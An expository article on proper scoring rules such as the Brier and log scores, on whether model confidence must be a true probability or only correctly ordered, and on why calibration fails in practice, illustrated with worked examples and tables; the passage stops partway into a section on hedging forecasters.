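# Proper scoring rules, and whether confidence estimates must be true probabilities or only correctly ordered

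## What is a proper scoring rule?

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast based on the stated probability and the outcome. For example, if someone puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, the penalty depends on that number and on whether it rains. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster can expect the smallest penalty by stating the true probability. Meteorologists devised the first such rules to check their own forecasts. Economists later adopted them to find out what people believe, and machine-learning researchers use them to train and test models that attach a probability to their answers. Public forecasting sites use them too. Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters by the Brier score, and Metaculus by the log score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

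A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct. Under a proper scoring rule, only the true probability earns the best expected score. A weaker standard would require only that confidence be higher for answers that are more likely to be correct.

### Which payment makes honesty the best policy?

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes a client who pays forecasters to state the probability of rain tomorrow. Each payment depends only on the stated probability and whether it rains, and each forecaster wants to maximize their expected payment. How should the client set the payments so that stating the actual probability gives the highest expected payment?

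Nobody can observe the probability itself. The client sees only whether it rains, and one day's weather cannot show whether 70% was the right figure. The payment must therefore be based on the stated number and the outcome, recorded as 1 for rain or 0 for no rain. Since the forecaster has to commit before the outcome is known, they will consider how much each possible forecast would pay on average.

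Write q for the report, y for the outcome, and S(q, y) for the penalty. (The textbook works with rewards. Most of the recent literature prefers penalties, where lower is better, as in golf, and flipping the sign turns one into the other.) If the true chance of rain is p, the expected penalty for reporting q is

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

which is simply the average over a great many days like this one. The rule S is proper if, whatever p may be, no report has a lower expected penalty than q = p. It is *strictly* proper if every other report has a higher one. Under a proper rule honesty never costs anything. Under a strictly proper rule dishonesty always does, at least in expectation. The distinction is worth having, because a flat fee that ignores the forecast altogether is proper, and useless.

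The forecaster doesn't know p and has only a belief about it. The same inequality covers this case, since a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.6 will calculate expected penalties with 0.6 and find that reporting 0.6 gives the lowest one. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, uses two forecasters to separate the reading about accuracy, where p is the true probability, from the reading about honesty, where p is the forecaster's belief. Alice believes the true probability and Babur believes a different one, so Alice gets the better score in the long run. But Babur still expects a worse score if he publishes anything other than what he believes.

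### Two proper rules and an improper one

Two strictly proper rules dominate practice. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between report and outcome:

(q − y)²

The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

−log q if it rains, and −log(1 − q) if it stays dry

If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, the penalty is 0.09 under the Brier score and 0.36 under the log score (with natural logarithms). If it stays dry, the penalties are 0.49 and 1.20. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1 receives an infinite penalty under the log score if it stays dry.

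The absolute difference |q − y| is not a proper scoring rule, because it can reward a forecaster for exaggerating. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 is off by 0.3 on the seven days in ten when it rains and by 0.7 on the other three, for an average error of 0.42. A forecaster who says 1 every time is off by 0 on seven days and by 1 on three, for a lower, and therefore better, average of 0.30.

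| Report, when the true chance is 0.7 | Absolute difference | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Squaring the error changes which forecast scores best. Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten. Under the absolute rule, raising the forecast from 0.7 to 1 reduces the penalty by 0.3 on each wet day and increases it by 0.3 on each dry day, so the total penalty falls because there are more wet days. Under the Brier score, the same change reduces the penalty by only 0.09 on each wet day and increases it by 0.51 on each dry day, so the total rises. Calculus shows that, whatever the forecaster's probability is, reporting it minimizes the expected Brier score. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that under the absolute rule the best report is always 0 or 1,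 depending on whether the forecaster's probability is below or above one half.

Brehmer and Gneiting also describe a way to make the absolute rule proper. The forecaster states a probability, and before scoring it, the grader replaces it with 0 or 1, whichever has the lower expected penalty if that probability is correct. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by misstating it. The resulting penalty is 1 if the stated probability is on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise, which is the misclassification rate used in machine learning. This rule is proper, and they defend it against bloggers who had called it improper, but it is not strictly proper. When the true chance is 0.7, every report above 0.5 has the same expected penalty of 0.3, so reporting 0.7 is no better than reporting 0.51.

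People respond to these incentives, though not always immediately. In *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games* (Palfrey and Wang, 2009), 48 Princeton students watched a replay of a two-choice game, move by move, and forecast what a player would do next. A third of them were paid by a Brier-type rule, a third by a log rule and a third by a linear rule, which is the absolute rule turned into a reward and pays the probability the student gave to the move that followed. The linear group's forecasts were closer to 0 and 1 and were poorly calibrated. The true frequencies in games of this sort generally lie between 0.35 and 0.65, so near-certain forecasts bore little relation to how people played. The two proper rules also produced significantly different forecasts from each other, although in theory both should elicit the same honest probability.

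Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, studied how quickly people learn the profitable strategy under an improper rule. They ran a forecasting experiment using only subjects who valued money in proportion to its amount. Over many periods, the subjects' behavior under the improper rule fitted the theory, but they could miss the profitable strategy in the early rounds, so an improper rule may look harmless in a short trial.

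### From rain to right answers

The same definition applies to confidence if the event is "this answer is correct" instead of a weather event. Given an input x, a predictor produces an answer and a confidence c(x) between 0 and 1. The *success probability* p(x) is the true conditional probability that the answer is correct, given x. If we code a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the Brier score of the confidence is again the squared difference between c(x) and the outcome. Confidence is *truthful* if c(x) equals p(x) on every input.

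Many classifiers produce a probability for each possible answer, and people usually take the largest as the confidence. Cross-entropy, which Mucsányi and colleagues call the most prominent loss for training neural-network classifiers, is the log score of the probability given to the right class.

In the study *Metacognition about the past and future*, subjects earned points based on the confidence they stated in their own judgments. A computer drew a number from 1 to 100. If the subject's stated confidence was higher, the subject won a point for a correct answer and lost one for a wrong answer. If it was lower, the subject instead played a lottery with the drawn number as the percentage chance of winning. Subjects who overstated their confidence would therefore sometimes bet on their answer when the lottery had better odds, and those who understated it would sometimes play the lottery when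 their answer had better odds. With stated confidence c and success probability s, the expected reward is 2cs − c², which is highest when c = s. Although the instructions don't mention squared error, the expected reward falls with the squared distance between c and s, just as the expected Brier penalty rises with it.

Truthfulness must hold for every input, but two weaker properties also matter. *Calibration* means that among all cases with confidence c, a share c are correct, so four in five answers at 0.8 are right. Researchers commonly measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy. The *ordering condition* means that whenever one input has a higher success probability than another, it also gets higher confidence. Researchers often measure ordering with the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than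 a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Truthful confidence has both properties, but neither alone is enough to make confidence truthful, as a small example shows.

### Four kinds of question, three reporters

A model answers four equally common kinds of question, with success probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.25. The input reveals only the kind of question, so nobody can tell which answers within a kind will be wrong. Three reporters assign confidence to the model's answers. The truthful reporter states the four success probabilities. The base-rate reporter always says 0.65, the model's overall accuracy. The overconfident reporter can tell the kinds apart but says 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90.

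| Success probability | Truthful | Base-rate | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| **Expected Brier score** | **0.159** | **0.228** | **0.303** |

The truthful reporter does best, as strict properness requires. The score is still not zero, because even someone who knows every probability can't know which answers will fail. The overconfident reporter puts the four kinds in the right order but still comes last, behind someone who makes no distinctions between them.

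Most of the added penalty from overconfidence comes from the hardest questions, where the overconfident reporter gives 0.90 but the model is right one time in four. The expected penalty there is 0.25 × 0.10² + 0.75 × 0.90², or 0.61, which is half of the reporter's total over the four kinds of question. On the easiest questions, where the reporter gives 0.99 instead of 0.95, the exaggeration adds almost nothing to the penalty.

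The base-rate reporter is calibrated because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.65, and 65% of the answers are right. But it gives the same confidence to a question the model nearly always gets right as to one the model usually gets wrong, so it fails the ordering condition completely.

Under an improper rule such as the absolute difference, the truthful reporter in this table would no longer have the lowest expected penalty. A fourth reporter who says 1 for the first three kinds and 0 for the last would have an expected penalty of 0.225, compared with 0.318 for the truthful reporter.

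### From weather forecasts to a general theory

The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters of his day knew how their superiors would score them, and they often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained of this "playing the system" and proposed a score that forecasters could not game. His formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern two-outcome score.

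Brier tested the score, where lower is better, on ten actual forecasts. It rained three times, and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another could have scored 0.42 at best, by giving a 0.3 chance of rain every time. Predicting dry weather with certainty every time would have scored 0.6. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he thinks he can improve his score by forecasting only probabilities of zero or one.

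The statistician I. J. Good introduced the log score in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the computer scientist John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of properness in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he would tell his "actual subjective probabilities". He also wanted the weatherman to run the experiments that the client would choose to run, given what they cost. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the business, along with a fair side bet on the weather.

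The word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. In 1971, Leonard Savage made proper scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability and gave a general method for constructing them. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; published in a journal in 2007) extended the theory from yes-or-no events and short lists of outcomes to forecasts of practically any quantity.

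### Do confidence estimates need all this?

Brier's paper also contains an early example of forecasts that were roughly in the right order but had the wrong probabilities. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, the stated chances were related to how often it rained but did not match it, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. This raises the question of how much anyone loses if the forecaster doesn't adjust it.

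Mucsányi and colleagues argue, under the heading "Do we really need proper scoring?", that correctly ordered confidence values are easier for a neural network to produce than true probabilities, and are enough for many applications, such as filtering out answers whose confidence falls below a cutoff. If the order is right, some increasing function will turn the confidence values into the true probabilities, but one still has to find that function.

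A user who only wants to discard the least reliable quarter of the answers can use the overconfident reporter's numbers unchanged, because 0.90 identifies the worst kind of question as well as 0.25 would. But a user who acts on 0.90 as a nine-in-ten chance of being right will find that three in four of those answers are wrong. Whether confidence must be a true probability or only correctly ordered depends on which of these users is typical.

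## Why must the best report equal the true conditional probability?

Suppose the true chance of rain is p and a forecaster reports q. Under the Brier score the penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Both sides expand to q² − 2pq + p. Only the first term on the right contains q. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so a report that differs from the true probability raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference. The second term comes from uncertainty about whether it will rain, and no report can lower it. When p is 0.7, this term is 0.21. A report of 0.9 adds 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.25.

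The same split explains the three reporters' scores. The truthful reporter scores 0.159, which is the average of p(1 − p) over the four kinds of question and is part of every reporter's score. The squared differences between the report and p add an average of 0.069 to the base-rate reporter's score and 0.144 to the overconfident reporter's.

For the log score the expected penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Mucsányi and colleagues find the best report by calculus. The slope of this expression in q is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is zero only at q = p. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so that point is the one minimum. Subtracting the honest forecaster's expected penalty leaves the cost of reporting q instead of p:

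p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical.

The Brier and log scores penalize the same error differently. When the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far off, and either one raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.04. The expected log penalty rises by 0.08 for the report of 0.5 and by 0.15 for the report of 0.9. The log penalty also changes if the report and the true probability are swapped, since reporting 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 adds 0.12, not 0.15. A condition that Gneiting and Raftery quote from Savage implies that, for yes-or-no events, only the Brier score and rescaled versions of it give the same extra penalty after such a swap.

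### A dome and a ruler

In both calculations, the expected penalty for an honest report is the scoring rule's *entropy*, written H(p), and the extra expected penalty for a dishonest report is the rule's *divergence*. For the Brier score, the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is the squared difference between the report and p. For the log score, the entropy is Shannon's entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

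A drawing shows why this works for every proper rule. Put the true probability on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and plot H above it. For the Brier score this gives a low dome, zero at both ends and 0.25 high in the middle. Now pick a report q, find the point on the dome above it, and lay a ruler so that it touches the dome there. The height of the ruler at the right-hand edge is the penalty if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the penalty if it doesn't. In symbols:

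S(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q) and S(q, 0) = H(q) − qH′(q)

where H′(q) is the slope of the dome at q. For a report of 0.9 under the Brier score, the dome is 0.09 high and its slope is −0.8. The ruler meets the right edge at 0.01 and the left edge at 0.81, which are the squares of 0.1 and 0.9.

For any fixed report, the expected penalty plotted against the true probability is a straight line. The expected penalty for honest reports is a curve, and each report's line touches it where the true probability equals that report. Because the curve bends downward on both sides of that point, the line lies above it everywhere else, so any report other than the true probability has a higher expected penalty. Under the squared-error penalty, for example, when the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.25, while reporting 0.7 has one of 0.21. The difference between the two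 is called the divergence.

Any concave curve, meaning one that never bends upward, produces a proper rule in this way. If the curve has no straight stretches, each ruler touches it at a single point and the rule is strictly proper. The misclassification rate is not strictly proper because its entropy, the smaller of p and 1 − p, is shaped like a tent with straight sides. A ruler laid on the right-hand side touches it from 0.5 to 1, so all reports above 0.5 share that ruler and receive the same loss.

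Conversely, every proper rule, apart from some odd cases involving infinite penalties, consists of a concave entropy and its tangent lines. For any fixed report, the expected penalty is a straight line in the true probability p, since it is p times one number plus (1 − p) times another. Under a proper rule, the expected penalty for an honest report at each p is the lowest of all these lines, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave. McCarthy and Savage gave this characterization for finite lists of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery proved it in general, using rewards instead of penalties, which makes the function convex. McCarthy's divergences later became famous in optimization as Bregman divergences, though *Proper Scoring Rules* notes that Bregman introduced them about ten years after McCarthy.

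How sharply the dome bends at a given probability determines what a small misstatement costs there. The Brier dome bends equally everywhere. The log score's dome bends more and more toward the ends and meets them vertically, so the ruler for a report very close to 1 is almost upright and hits the left edge very high up. Hence the unlimited penalty for false certainty. (The bend also shows how much weight the rule gives to decisions that turn on that probability.)

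### A report nearer the truth costs less

Under a strictly proper rule, moving a report toward the true probability helps even if the forecaster can't reach it exactly. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the choice is between reporting 0.8 and reporting 0.9. Each report's expected penalty, plotted against the true chance, is a straight line. Because the rule is strictly proper, the line for 0.9 is lower where the true chance is 0.9, and the line for 0.8 is lower where it is 0.8. Two different straight lines can cross only once, so these cross somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9. The line for 0.8 is therefore lower everywhere to the left of 0.8, so when the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.8 has the lower expected penalty.

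Moving a report toward the true probability without passing it always lowers the expected penalty, so even partial corrections are worthwhile. This property is called *order sensitivity*. If the overconfident reporter cut its confidence on the hardest questions from 0.90 to 0.60, still far above the true 0.25, its expected Brier penalty on those questions would fall from 0.61 to 0.31.

Order sensitivity compares two reports about the same event, whereas the ordering condition compares confidence on different inputs.

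When two reports lie on opposite sides of the true probability, a proper scoring rule doesn't always give the closer one the better expected score. If the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.9 is closer than a report of 0.45, and the Brier score gives it a smaller expected penalty. The log score gives it a larger one. Compared with reporting 0.7, the expected log penalty is about 0.15 higher for 0.9 and 0.13 higher for 0.45. Gneiting and Raftery describe a stricter requirement, studied by Friedman and Nau in the 1980s, that a report closer to the truth must always have a better expected score. Whether a proper rule can meet this requirement depends on how distance is measured. The Brier score meets it for yes-or-no events when distance is the absolute difference between probabilities. For continuous density forecasts, Nau showed that no proper rule meets it under several common distances,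 including the total absolute difference.

### From one event to many inputs

A model has to attach confidence to many different answers, and its grade is the average penalty over all of them. If w(x) is the share of cases with input x, the expected average is

the sum over x of w(x) · [p(x) · S(c(x), 1) + (1 − p(x)) · S(c(x), 0)]

Each bracket is a one-event problem, and the confidence on each input appears in only one bracket. A reporter who can choose c(x) freely for every input can therefore minimize the sum by minimizing each bracket separately. Since the scoring rule is strictly proper, each minimum is at c(x) = p(x). Overstating confidence on hard questions can't make up for understating it on easy ones, because both errors add to the sum.

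The one exception is an input that never occurs. It has weight zero, so its confidence can be anything without affecting the average. When the inputs vary continuously, the same holds for any set of inputs with total probability zero, so mathematicians say that c(x) must equal p(x) "almost everywhere". The optimum therefore does not constrain confidence for kinds of input absent from the data.

Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result as Theorem 8 of their review. A scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, the average penalty is lowest only when the forecast for each input is the conditional distribution of the outcome given that input, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. If a rule is merely proper, the conditional distribution still achieves the lowest average penalty, but other forecasts may achieve it too. The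 argument above proves the forward direction. The converse follows because, when the input is constant, the claim about many inputs becomes the definition of properness for one event.

A training loss that scores each forecast against its outcome and averages the results can recover the true conditional probabilities from *every* source of data only if it is strictly proper. An improper loss may still succeed on particular data. For example, the absolute difference rewards reports of 0 or 1, which are correct wherever the outcome is certain given the input.

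*Proper Scoring Rules* compares the theorem with the more familiar one that the conditional average of an outcome is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. For a yes-or-no event coded as 0 or 1, the conditional average is the conditional probability and the squared error is the Brier score, so both theorems give the same best prediction.

### True given what?

The theorem concerns the probability *given the input*, so the best report depends on what the input contains. In the running example, the input reveals the kind of question. If a reporter can tell only whether a question belongs to the two easier kinds or the two harder ones, the best confidence is 0.875 for the easier pair and 0.425 for the harder. A reporter who sees nothing does best by saying 0.65 every time, as the base-rate reporter does, because 0.65 is the true conditional probability given no information.

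| What the reporter can see | Best confidences | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.228 |
| Easier or harder pair | 0.875, 0.425 | 0.177 |
| Kind of question | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.25 | 0.159 |
| Whether the answer is right | 1 or 0 | 0 |

The report in every row is the true probability given that row's information, and the score improves down the table. This also follows from the dome. The entropy of an averaged probability is never less than the average of the separate entropies, so using extra information correctly can't worsen a reporter's expected score.

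The last row poses a problem for factual questions. If a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, its success probability given the full wording of the question is 0, and if it always answers "Canberra", the probability is 1. Whenever a question has one fixed right answer and a model always answers it in the same way, the success probability given the whole question can only be 0 or 1. To reach the optimum, a confidence function with access to the full text would have to separate every right answer from every wrong one, which would require already knowing most of the answers.

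A confidence of 0.8 on such a question can still be correct, but only as a statement about a group of similar questions. It might mean that four in five answers are right among questions that share the features the confidence estimate uses. The theorem applies unchanged if those features are treated as the input. Intermediate probabilities also arise when the model samples its answers at random, or when the right answer itself varies.

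That variation may come from the people who label the data. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied cases where annotators disagree, such as skin lesions that some dermatologists would call malignant and others benign. If 70% of annotators choose one label, its probability is 0.7 when the truth is defined as a random annotator's label, and 1 when it is defined as the majority vote. In an artificial data set with such a 70/30 group, they trained a small network on the voted labels and then adjusted its confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single constant. They chose the constant to fit the voted labels, so the calibration error against the vote fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against random annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

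Their remedy also illustrates that a proper rule can recover probabilities from single outcomes alone, provided that there are many of them and they come from the right distribution. They again chose the constant with the log score, but against individual annotators' labels. On all their benchmarks, one randomly drawn label per example gave results as good as the full record of votes.

For a human forecaster, p is a belief, and the score doesn't depend on how much evidence supports it. Two people may both say 0.5 about a coin, one after a thousand tosses and the other before anyone has tossed it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether a loss could reward a learner for honestly reporting its uncertainty about p as a probability distribution over p's possible values. They concluded that there seems to be no such loss.

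For a yes-or-no event, the penalty depends on the report and the outcome, so the penalty a learner expects from a given report depends only on the average of p under its beliefs. Two learners with the same average expect the same penalty from every possible report, even if their beliefs differ in other ways. Therefore, no rule can make one report strictly best for the first learner and a different report strictly best for the second.

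### From class labels to confidence

Neural-network classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy on class labels, without a separate score for confidence. Mucsányi and colleagues examine whether the guarantee also applies to the largest class probability, which users take as the confidence.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss always equals the log score of the network's confidence, so training on one is equivalent to training on the other. Suppose a network gives class A a probability of 0.3, so it predicts class B with a confidence of 0.7. If the label is B, the prediction is right and both losses are −log 0.7. If the label is A, the prediction is wrong and both are −log 0.3.

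With three or more classes, cross-entropy and the log score of the confidence differ when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the class probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third class is correct. Cross-entropy depends on the probability of the correct class, so it is −log 0.1, or 2.30. The log score of the confidence depends on the total probability outside the top class, so it is −log 0.4, or 0.92. Cross-entropy is therefore never smaller than the confidence penalty, but minimizing an upper bound doesn't in general minimize the quantity it bounds.

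Mucsányi and colleagues close the gap with a different argument. Cross-entropy is strictly proper for the whole list of class probabilities, so its expected value is lowest only when every probability in the list is true. The largest is then the true probability that the predicted class is correct. This step is sound, and it works for any strictly proper score of the class probabilities, including the Brier score summed over classes. It requires reaching the optimum, which limited data or too simple a model may prevent.

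They also tested this experimentally, in response to the common criticism that cross-entropy makes networks overconfident. They drew points from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, for which the true class probabilities can be calculated, and trained a small network to tell the clusters apart. The network's probabilities were almost indistinguishable from the true ones, with slight deviations in the corners, where data were sparse.

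One could instead train a model on the log score of its confidence, where the event is that its prediction is correct. This loss has the same solutions as cross-entropy for two classes, but not for three. Mucsányi and colleagues say that the solutions are the same, but one of their own examples is a three-class counterexample. Let the true probabilities of classes A, B and C be 0.50, 0.15 and 0.35.

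| Forecast for A, B, C | Prediction and confidence | Chance it is right | Expected log score of the confidence | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.15, 0.35 | A, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.999 |
| 0.32, 0.33, 0.35 | C, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.647 | 1.103 |
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | B, 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.515 | 1.104 |

They use the second forecast to show that confidence can be truthful about an inferior prediction, and they expect training to correct this because the network can also change which class it ranks first. But the direct loss is lower for C than for A, and lowest for B, the least likely class, even though a confidence of 0.34 is more than twice B's chance of being right. An answer that is almost certainly wrong has low entropy because its outcome is easy to forecast, and here that reduces the loss by more than the overstated confidence adds. This can't happen with two classes,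 because the top class always has a confidence of at least 0.5. With ten classes, the incentive to predict an unlikely class is stronger. Predicting a class that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence just above 0.1, gives a loss of about 0.11, while reporting a confidence of 0.95 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right gives a loss of 0.20.

A proper score guarantees truthful confidence only when the answer is fixed. If training can also change the answer, a model may get a low penalty by giving predictably bad answers with low confidence.

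This may bear on an experiment in the same textbook. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with cross-entropy reached about 67% accuracy, while one trained on the direct loss averaged 54%, even after tuning. On handwritten digits, where nearly every label is obvious, the two losses gave equivalent results, though the direct loss took longer. Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the difference to a rougher loss surface, which makes good solutions harder to find. That may be part of the reason, but the direct loss also has different solutions from cross-entropy. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because it scores the forecast against the label, which doesn't depend on the class the network predicts.

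## When does a proper score fail to produce truthful confidence?

Under a strictly proper score, truthful confidence has the lowest expected penalty, but a model or a person may still fail to reach it. A model may be unable to express the true probabilities or may have seen too few cases to learn them. A forecaster may want something other than a low average penalty, and a published forecast may change the event it describes. These failures distort the numbers, but only some of them also put the numbers in the wrong order, which is a reason to ask only for the correct order.

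### Models that can't express the truth

The proof that the best confidence equals the success probability assumes a reporter can choose the confidence on each input freely. A real model uses the same limited set of adjustable numbers for every input, so changing its confidence on one input changes it on others. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates classes with straight boundaries, trained on data with a curved pattern. No setting of this model produces the true probabilities, so minimizing a proper score doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence, even with unlimited data.

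Suppose the four kinds of question in the running example differ in length, and the model's confidence has to follow a straight line from the shortest kind to the longest. The table gives the line with the lowest expected Brier score in two cases. In the first, longer questions are harder. In the second, the shortest questions are vague and the model gets only 60% of them right.

| Length | Success probability, case 1 | Best line | Success probability, case 2 | Best line |
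|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Short | 0.80 | 0.765 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Long | 0.60 | 0.535 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Longest | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

In the first case every number is slightly wrong, but the order is right and the expected score is 0.161, almost as good as the 0.159 of truthful confidence. In the second case the model is more confident about the vague questions than about the ones it gets right 95% of the time, and the score worsens to 0.210. A limited model can get the order wrong as well as the probabilities. Correct order is easier to achieve than true probabilities only if the limitation just distorts the confidence scale.

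### Too little data

On a finite sample, the average penalty is lowest when confidence matches the success rates in that sample, which may differ from the true ones. If every question appears only once, each success rate is 0 or 1. A model flexible enough to memorize the sample can then reach zero training penalty by assigning each case its observed outcome, 0 or 1, with complete certainty, and its confidence on new questions may be worthless.

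Overfitting can also make the probabilities worse while the answers improve. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss an experiment from the 2017 paper *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, in which researchers trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. When they reduced the size of the training steps partway through, the error rate and the log score on test images both improved immediately. The log score then got worse, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

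Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training penalty further by assigning higher probabilities to the classes it predicts. Raising the probability of a correct class from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the log penalty from 0.010 to 0.001. If the predicted class for a new image is wrong, the same increase raises the penalty from 4.6 to 6.9.

This failure gives some support to the weaker requirement that confidences only be correctly ordered. With two classes, multiplying all of a network's raw scores by the same factor greater than 1 pushes every confidence toward 1 but doesn't change their order. If overfitting mostly stretches the scale in this way, the order survives, and someone with labelled data can correct the scale afterwards. If the network memorizes its training data, the order may not survive. Accurate networks aren't always overconfident, however.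 Mucsányi and colleagues also describe later image classifiers, including vision transformers, that were both more accurate and well calibrated without any correction.

### Training that stops short

Even if a model can express the true probabilities and has plenty of data, training may not find them. The CIFAR-10 comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, described earlier, used a network too small to fit the training images closely. When they trained it directly on the log score of its confidence, it improved more slowly and stopped improving much earlier than with cross-entropy.

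The cross-entropy network also had better Brier and log scores. The other network was much less accurate but had a very slightly lower calibration error, so it would have ranked higher on calibration alone.

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier and log scores are easier to compare than those two objectives because they share the same optimum. Suppose a network turns a raw score into a probability with the usual S-shaped function, and it gives 0.99 to an event that doesn't happen. Training changes the raw score in proportion to the slope of the penalty, which is 0.99 for the log score but only 0.02 for the Brier score, because the S-curve is nearly flat at such extreme values. The log score therefore corrects this confident mistake about fifty times as strongly.

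These difficulties show that truthful confidence is hard to reach, but they aren't a reason to require only correct ordering, because a network that stops learning early may also get the order wrong. The practical remedy is to choose a proper score that is easier to minimize.

### Proper scores that disagree

The earlier comparison of reports of 0.9 and 0.45 showed that the Brier and log scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently. The disagreement can be large when one report is close to certainty. If the true chance of rain is 0.9, and one forecaster says 0.999 while another says 0.75, the first has the better expected Brier score and the second has the better expected log score.

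| Report, when the true chance is 0.9 | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.692 |
| 0.75 | 0.113 | 0.398 |

The report of 0.999 is closer to 0.9 and has the better Brier score. But its log score is much worse, because the log penalty is 6.9 on the one day in ten without rain.

The disagreement reflects differences in what users need from a forecast. Someone who cancels a picnic if the chance of rain is above 0.8 makes the right decision with a forecast of 0.999 and the wrong one with 0.75. Someone who takes an expensive precaution only if the chance is above 0.99 does better with 0.75.

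Proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, a point for which Waghmare and Ziegel cite Patton (2020). According to *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026), Patton showed that this can happen if a forecast comes from a misspecified model, if it contains estimation error, or if the forecasters' information isn't nested, meaning each knows something the other doesn't.

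The last condition means that two truthful forecasters can rank differently under different proper scores. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Ann knows whether it will rain on three days in ten, and says 0 or 1 on those days. She has no idea on the other days and says 0.5. Ben has a moderately good clue every day and says 0.8 or 0.2. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each states the true probability given what they know. If lower scores are better, Ben has the better expected Brier score (0.160 against Ann's 0.175), but Ann has the better expected log score (0.485 against Ben's 0.500).

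If one forecaster knows everything another knows and both report truthfully, no proper score can rank the better-informed one lower. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of three honest forecasters with increasing information and two who had the best information but distorted their forecasts. Two strictly proper scores ranked the honest forecasters by how much they knew, with the best-informed one first overall. An improper linear score ranked one of the two distorting forecasters, a pessimist, first.

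When proper scores rank forecasters differently, *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends choosing one that reflects the user's actual costs, if the user knows them. It also advises organizers to announce the score before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, organizers could pick whichever score favors the forecaster they like.

Measuring only the order wouldn't avoid the choice. Ben's AUROC is higher than Ann's (0.80 against about 0.76), which agrees with the Brier score here, but that gives a user with Ann's kind of decisions no reason to prefer Ben. The disagreement is a reason to match the score to the use, but it doesn't settle whether the use needs probabilities.

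### People who hedge

Proper scoring rules assume that a forecaster wants the best expected score. Many people would accept a slightly lower average payment to avoid a bad result. They can do this by moving their report toward 50%, which makes the possible payments more equal.

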